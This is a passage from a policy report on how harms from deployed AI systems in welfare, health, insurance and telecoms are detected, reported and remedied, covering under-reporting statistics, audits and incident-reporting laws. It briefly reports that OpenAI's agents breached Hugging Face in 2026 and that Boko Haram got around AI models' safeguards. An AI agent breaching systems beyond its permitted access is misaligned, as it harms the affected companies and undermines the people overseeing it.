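As more people get phones, a larger share of harm is reported. Suppose a system harms 1,000 families every year, and 10 per cent of those with a phone complain, against 1 per cent of those without. If the share with a phone rises from 40 to 60 per cent, complaints rise from 46 to 64, an increase of 39 per cent with no change in harm. If the system improved and harmed only 750 families in the second year, complaints would still rise from 46 to 48, hiding the improvement.

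The deployer could calculate separate trends for families with and without phones. In this example, both trends would correctly show no change in the first case and a 25 per cent fall in the second. However, the deployer would need to know how many affected families had phones in each year, and new phone owners may be slower to complain than people who have had phones for a decade. Campaigns can have a larger effect on reporting than phones. Buabeng and colleagues cite a tenfold rise in Ghana's drug reaction reports between 2012 and 2018, which does not mean that its medicines became ten times as dangerous.

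### Learning from duplicate reports

City governments face the same difficulty with fallen trees and potholes. A neighbourhood with few reports may have few problems or few people who report them. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) separates the two using duplicate reports. The first report shows that a problem exists, and how quickly further reports arrive shows how readily people there report such problems.

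The same idea could work for a broken fingerprint reader in a ration shop. Suppose 100 readers in one district each stay broken for ten days after the first report, and 50 further reports arrive in that time. The reporting rate is

50 / (100 × 10) = 0.05 reports per reader per day

If people report at the same rate before the first report as after it, a broken reader goes unreported for an average of 1/0.05 = 20 days. In a second district with 150 further reports, the average is about seven days. If a reader stays broken for 30 days, the chance that nobody reports it is e^(−0.05 × 30), or 22 per cent, in the first district and about 1 per cent in the second.

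Liu and colleagues applied this method to 223,416 requests about street trees in New York. They estimated that a typical hazardous tree went unreported for 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. Problems with roots and pavements went unreported for about 111 days in Manhattan and 221 days in Queens. People reported similar problems faster in neighbourhoods with more graduates, higher incomes and a larger white population. Population density didn't explain these differences. The city's parks department was considering more inspections in places where people report slowly.

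The estimated delays are probably too short because the calculation doesn't account for the roughly two-thirds of problems that, in the model, attract no further reports however long they last.

The method requires people to report independently, so Liu and colleagues recommend it for public problems that strangers come across separately. It can't be used for a wrong insurance premium, which only one household sees. Even a broken fingerprint reader is a doubtful case, because people in the queue may agree that one of them will call. Complaint staff also have to keep duplicate reports and link them to the original.

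### Testing whether a group is over-represented

Many AI harms are private, so there are no duplicate reports to count. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that individual reports can reveal such harms, but that somebody has to combine them before anyone can act. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining them in a test that compares a group's share of the reports with its share of everyone the system affected.

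Suppose households headed by women make up 20 per cent of those that an insurer assessed and 35 per cent of those that complained. They are over-represented by a factor of 1.75. This could mean that the insurer harms them more often or that they complain more readily. Dai and colleagues deal with this by setting a limit on the second explanation. If the group files at most 1.25 times as many reports per harm as the average, then

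relative risk ≥ 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4

The insurer therefore harms these households at least 40 per cent more often than the average household. If they might be twice as likely as the average household to complain when harmed, the result is 0.875, which is below 1, so the test doesn't show that they are harmed more often. The analyst has to choose the limit on how much more readily they complain, because it can't be estimated from the reports.

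A deployer can update the test after every report instead of waiting until the end of the year, with a threshold strict enough to keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below, say, 10 per cent across all the groups. Dai and colleagues tried this on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. Their tests flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 111 reports, depending on the settings. But they had selected the reports that mentioned myocarditis, and doctors' case studies had first raised the suspicion of a link to the vaccines.

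The researchers also used mortgage data to simulate complaints from rejected applicants, divided into 115 groups by race, sex and age. Their preferred test needed about 400 to 640 complaints to flag a group over-represented by a factor of 1.2, and about 4,600 to 16,400 for a factor of 1.8. Under one pattern of reporting, one of the stricter tests had not reached a result after 40,000 complaints. Ghana's national centre received 35 drug reaction reports from Ho in five years. At that rate, a local complaint office could wait a very long time for a result.

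The test is also least useful for the people who report least. Suppose families without phones suffer twice the average rate of harm but report each harm only a quarter as often as the average family. Their share of complaints will be half their share of the population (2 × 0.25), so the test won't flag them. A flag is a good reason to investigate a group, but a group that seldom complains may suffer a high rate of harm without being flagged.

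Visiting a random sample of refused families could show how readily each group complains, but it takes many visits. If 5 per cent of wrongly refused families complain in one group and 10 per cent in another, the ministry needs about 435 wrongly refused families from each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If 15 per cent of refusals are wrong, finding that many takes about 2,900 visits per group. That many visits would measure each group's harm rate directly, so the ministry would no longer need the test. The ministry can best use the test to decide which groups to visit first, as long as it sets aside some visits for groups that hardly ever complain.

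## Who must receive the evidence and act on it

After a survey, audit or recheck finds a harm, somebody still has to correct it. In 2019 and 2020 Eticas, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, audited software that a Latin American government used to identify children whose rights were at risk. The software scored 3.9 million children, and local offices in pilot areas received a monthly list of those with the highest scores. It achieved 0.94 out of 1 on the official measure of how well it ranked children, but the auditors found that it had failed to flag 27 per cent of the children who were separated from their families. It also scored 16- and 17-year-olds, although its developers had left that age group out of the training data.

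Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it. Six years later, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) described the findings in *Open Veins of AI Auditing* without naming the country, and could not say whether anyone had acted on them. This evidence reached the people in charge, unlike the drug reports that stopped at a municipal office in Ghana. But the families probably never heard about it, and no outside authority could demand changes.

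A finding leads to a remedy only if it reaches someone who can obtain the system's data, order changes or a suspension, and make sure those affected are told. A court in Buenos Aires did much of this after two civil society organisations challenged the city's facial recognition system, which could legally search only for fugitives. Court-ordered technical examinations found that the system had been used to search for more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list, and in 2022 a judge declared it unconstitutional. Kenya's Ombudsman had less effect, because its order to the health insurer got journalists a reply but not the formula's weights.

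### Reporting laws and their gaps

The table lists the main rules that require, or would require, companies to report AI failures.

| Rule | Who must report | What they must report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Developers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California's frontier AI law | A few developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches, loss of control | In force |
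| New York's frontier AI law | A few developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches, loss of control | Starts in 2027 |
| India's telecom security rules | Telecom companies | Security incidents, within six hours | In force |
| Indian telecom regulator's plan | Telecom companies | Serious AI failures | Proposed |

The European rule is the most detailed. The AI Act's *Article 73* requires developers of high-risk systems to report a serious incident to the authority of the member state where it happened. High-risk systems include those that decide who gets essential services. A ministry that has a system built and runs it under its own name counts as the developer. The deadline is normally 15 days, but 10 after a death and two after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The developer must investigate, and it must tell the authority before altering the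 system in a way that could hide the cause. After receiving the report, the authority has seven days to take appropriate measures.

The outer deadlines run from the day the developer, or in some cases the deployer, learns of the incident, so they never begin for a harm that nobody notices. Article 72 is meant to help by requiring developers to monitor their systems under a written plan, but it will help with such harms only if the plans include active checks such as follow-up calls. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for the plans.

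That is three months before the first high-risk rules take effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and credit, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the same dates for incident reports.

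Many older systems will be exempt for longer. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, a developer can keep selling a model that was on the market before the relevant date, with no additional obligations, as long as its design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but a private lender's scoring system could stay exempt indefinitely.

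The Omnibus also gives the EU's AI Office sole charge of most systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, such as a chatbot that a company builds on its own model. The office can inspect premises, demand access to a system, order a company to keep its data, and restrict or withdraw the product. It will receive the serious incident reports for high-risk systems of this kind, and must pass the information to the country where the developer or its representative is based, which may not be where the harm happened.

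Article 73 does not require anyone to tell the person who was harmed. If an incident breaches fundamental rights, the national authority must inform public bodies that protect those rights, such as equality regulators. Under the Omnibus, these bodies can also obtain documents they need from the authority, which must ask the developer or deployer for them if necessary. They could use this information to find victims, but it would be simpler to require the deployer to write to everyone affected by the same error, since deployers usually have their contact details.

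The American laws are designed for much larger dangers. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* describes what happened in 2026 after OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report. A wrong insurance premium would not meet it either. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but the EU does not require an independent investigation.

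### India and Africa

India has no general AI law. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) explains that India's telecom and computer security rules cover security incidents, and its data protection law covers breaches of personal data. If an algorithm gave one group of customers a slower connection without any breach, the telecom company would not have to report it.

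In November 2026 India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, issued guidelines for AI security audits. Business Standard's *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms* (2026) says the guidelines call for incident reports within six hours and for companies to keep logs for 180 days. The six-hour deadline makes sense for a cyberattack, but 180 days is too short for many wrongful refusals. Bismillah Bee in Hyderabad still had no ration card more than two years after officials refused her, and logs kept for 180 days would have been gone by then.

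The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) has proposed a broader rule. According to Hindustan Times' *TRAI wants telcos to report serious AI failures to the regulator* (2026), telecom companies would have to report serious AI failures. They would also be directly answerable for their AI, including systems they buy from vendors, so they could no longer blame the supplier. But this is only a proposal, and it would not cover welfare or health. Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) describes a renewed debate over whether India needs stronger binding oversight.

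Africa has more AI strategies than duties to report AI harms. The African Union adopted an AI strategy for its 55 member states in 2024. Orembo, who sits on the technical committee drafting Kenya's AI policy, reports that the country's Communications Authority has set up a regulatory sandbox to supervise new AI applications. Sandboxes usually cover companies that apply to join, so this one is unlikely to cover an insurance formula that the government already uses nationwide.

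### When the developer is abroad

Suppose a European company sells the same benefits software in Portugal and Zambia, and an error cuts off disabled people's benefits in both countries. Once Article 73 applies, the company may have to report the Portuguese cases. It has no similar duty for the Zambian ones, because the article covers systems on the EU market and requires companies to report to the member state where the incident occurred. The Zambian ministry might not hear about the error even after the company has fixed it in Portugal.

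Galdon Clavell and Magaard point out that the documentation, the training process and the people affected can each be in a different jurisdiction, so everyone involved can say the obligation is someone else's. A small country also has little leverage over a company that earns most of its money elsewhere.

A contract can close part of this gap without waiting for a treaty. The Zambian ministry could require the company to report any serious fault found in the same product anywhere, keep a copy of every version, give investigators access and pay to correct wrong decisions. The ministry would have the most leverage before it signs. Raju and Ravindran (2025), in *AI Incident Reporting Framework for India*, also want contracts to specify who must respond to an incident. But a contract would not cover a nurse who uses a foreign chatbot on her own phone, because her ministry did not buy it.

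### HealthAI's early warning system

Regulators could also warn one another. HealthAI, which calls itself the Global Agency for Responsible AI in Health, runs a network for this purpose. The United Kingdom joined first, in June 2025, and Singapore, India, Zambia, Vietnam, Brazil and Indonesia followed that year. Peru and the Philippines joined in January 2026. Zambia is the only African member.

Members of HealthAI's network sign an agreement that includes rules for sharing data. They can then use the Global Early Warning System to report adverse events and coordinate their responses. HealthAI's description of the network does not define an adverse event or mention any warning issued or case handled. Until there is evidence that the system finds harm, it is better understood as an agreement to share warnings.

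The system could be very useful when several countries use the same product. If Brazil's regulator discovered that an app confused adult and child doses, Zambia's could check its own clinics the next day. But only governments and public regulators can join, so a nurse's report has to reach her national regulator before regulators in other countries can see it. The system will therefore have the same gaps as its members' own reporting.

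HealthAI also offers training and helps members find weaknesses in their regulation. At first, this may improve detection more than the warning system does. HealthAI advertises membership as a way to speed up approvals and bring in new revenue for regulators. That revenue could pay for monitoring, but a regulator that relies on approval fees may hesitate to suspend a product.

### Fewer than twenty audits in a decade

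Regulators can't act on evidence that nobody collects. Galdon Clavell and Magaard searched for published audits and assessments of AI systems in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. They counted only work by outsiders, including work the system's owner or funder had commissioned. They found fewer than twenty in ten years, or 10 to 15 by the strictest definition, although Latin America's public sector alone has 234 documented algorithms. They found no full audit of a deployed system in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean.

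The count excludes journalism, such as the reconstruction of Kenya's insurance formula. It also leaves out unpublished audits, including two of the three that Eticas describes as its own. The true number of audits is therefore higher, but an unpublished audit is of little use to the people the system affects.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard think the main obstacle is money. They estimate that about a dozen institutions provide most of the $350 million to $600 million a year dedicated to AI in development. To their knowledge, none of these institutions makes independent evaluation a binding condition of its funding. They want funders to require an independent evaluation of every system, proportionate to the system's power over people. They also want funders to secure the right to publish the results before the results are known.

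This would be affordable. If funders set aside 2 per cent of that money, they would have $7 million to $12 million a year, enough for 140 to 240 evaluations at an assumed $50,000 each.

Some evidence suggests that conditions of this kind work. Galdon Clavell and Magaard note that registrations of medical trials tripled within two years after journals made registration a condition of publication in 2005. Among large, publicly funded heart trials, the share reporting a benefit fell from 57 to 8 per cent after registration became mandatory, though other changes in research may explain part of that fall. But passing a rule is not enough to ensure compliance. Fewer than 5 per cent of the employers covered by a New York City law on hiring algorithms published the audit it required.

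Eticas sells audits, and Galdon Clavell is president of an association of algorithmic auditors, so both would gain if funders took this advice. That is a reason for caution about their claim that money matters more than capacity. Their count of audits is easier to trust, because anyone who knows of an audit they left out can name it.

### Who should be in charge

Other proposals would give the job to public bodies. Iradukunda wants African governments to set up national incident monitoring, support the journalists, researchers and civil society groups best placed to notice harm, and share findings with other countries. She also argues that African incidents can warn the rest of the world. For example, a July 2026 report described how the terrorist group Boko Haram had bypassed the safeguards of widely available AI models. This argument may persuade foreign governments to fund monitoring,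 but they would have less reason to fund the monitoring of ration cards.

Orembo prefers a regional safety institute under the African Union, because few of the continent's countries could afford their own. The institute would pool scarce experts, test imported systems in African languages and work closely with civil society. Galdon Clavell and Magaard say that existing national safety institutes study the most advanced models and have no mandate to monitor systems already in use. An African institute that copied them would miss most of the harms Orembo describes.

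Agarwal and Nene prefer to use existing regulators. For Indian telecoms they suggest TRAI or the Telecommunication Engineering Centre, which would collect reports, publish guidance and penalise companies that don't comply. Companies that report in good faith would get some legal protection, and customers could report voluntarily. The shared database would hide the names of those who report, which should encourage companies to be honest, but customers could not use it to find out which company's system had failed.

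The table compares the four proposals on what each body would need in order to act.

| Proposal | Money | Independence | Access to data | Power to stop a system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National monitoring | New public or donor funds | Weak if a ministry monitors its own government | Public reports, unless a law adds more | None without a regulator |
| African Union institute | Costs shared between countries | Some distance from any one ministry | Voluntary, unless members require it | None |
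| Sector regulator | An existing budget, which may be small | Varies, and industry may have influence | Can often demand it from companies | Often, for companies it licenses |
| Funder's condition | Part of each project's budget | The funder also wants its project to succeed | Set by the contract | Can withhold later payments |

A sector regulator is the strongest candidate to receive and act on evidence about private lenders, telecoms and clinics, because it may already be able to fine them or suspend their licences. It has less power over other parts of the government. A telecoms regulator has no authority over a welfare ministry, and a health regulator may find it politically impossible to suspend the president's insurance scheme.

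Funders can reach some government systems that regulators can't, and they can insist on access before the first payment. But they have no leverage over a system that a government or lender pays for itself, and their influence fades when the grant ends. Relying on a funder's goodwill also has limits. A funder prompted the audit of the child-welfare software and secured broad access to the data, but the report stayed secret.

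Raju and Ravindran suggest combining several of these powers. An independent ombudsman would run a national database linked to local ones, collecting mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports from citizens and cases from the news. Regulators in each sector could then impose fines or take an AI system out of use. People could complain first to the organisation concerned and then to a national body, and a public register would list the government's AI systems. The proposal is only a discussion paper, and the scheme would be expensive. But it would separate the body that receives evidence from the ministry that may be at fault, and regulators would have the power to act on that evidence.

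### Would monitoring overload weak agencies?

An agency with three overworked inspectors may handle its existing duties worse if it also has to monitor AI. Even the EU gave delays in setting up national oversight as one reason for the Omnibus. Galdon Clavell and Magaard themselves say their hardest constraint is that many agencies lack the staff or mandate to respond to a system's findings.

They reply that evaluation can be cheap and that capacity grows once somebody pays for it. Eticas worked with GIZ, Germany's development agency, to assess 13 systems in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region, mostly at an early stage, and found practical improvements for every one. For a Ugandan system that estimates coffee yields, these included balancing the numbers of men and women in the training data and removing farmers' names before publishing records. But these were light assessments of willing teams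 by experienced auditors, so we can infer little from them about what a small agency could do with a hostile company.

A better approach is to make the deployer responsible for most of the checking. A regulator could require a welfare ministry to pay an outside team to recheck 400 random refusals a year. The regulator would then revisit 40 of those families itself. If the team had misjudged 10 per cent of cases, the regulator would have a 98.5 per cent chance of finding at least one mistake. The regulator could start with the few systems that can take away food, medical care or income.

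### Would it delay useful tools?

If an AI system would save lives, people could die while paperwork delays it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard say that, in their experience, evaluation helps systems work better and does not slow adoption. They do not report how long the projects they assessed had to wait, so their claim about adoption speed is an informed opinion.

The delay depends mainly on when the checks happen. A long review before launch keeps the tool from everybody, whereas monitoring can start on the day it launches. At Penda Health's clinics in Kenya, researchers measured the effects of an AI assistant while half of the clinical officers were using it. The other officers' patients had to wait, but nobody yet knew whether the assistant would have helped them. Some testing before launch is still worth the delay for a tool with serious known dangers, because monitoring after launch can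 detect harm only once people have been hurt.

### Could monitoring become surveillance of the poor?

Many methods for finding harm collect sensitive information about poor people, including their illnesses, debts and possessions. A welfare ministry could use the same home visits to look for reasons to cut benefits. The Buenos Aires case shows that officials may use a system well beyond its legal purpose. Some Kenyans who answered the insurer's questionnaire already felt as if they were under investigation.

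Collecting less data can make harm harder to detect. The developers of the child-welfare software left out whether a child was indigenous, but indigenous children still received higher risk scores than others, and the omission made this disparity harder to monitor. The auditors recommended recording indigenous and migrant status but using them only to evaluate the system.

The EU has adopted a similar compromise. The Omnibus lets developers and deployers use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only when strictly necessary. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they must first consider less sensitive or artificial data, and if they do use sensitive data, they must restrict access to it, limit sharing and delete it in good time.

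A country without such a law could put the same limits in the contract for a recheck. The outside team would keep the families' names and answers, and the ministry would receive only the error rate, the causes and the names of families who agree to have their cases corrected. The contract should also forbid the ministry from reducing a family's benefits because of anything the family says. Without that promise, families with something to lose may refuse to take part, which would make the estimated error rate wrong.
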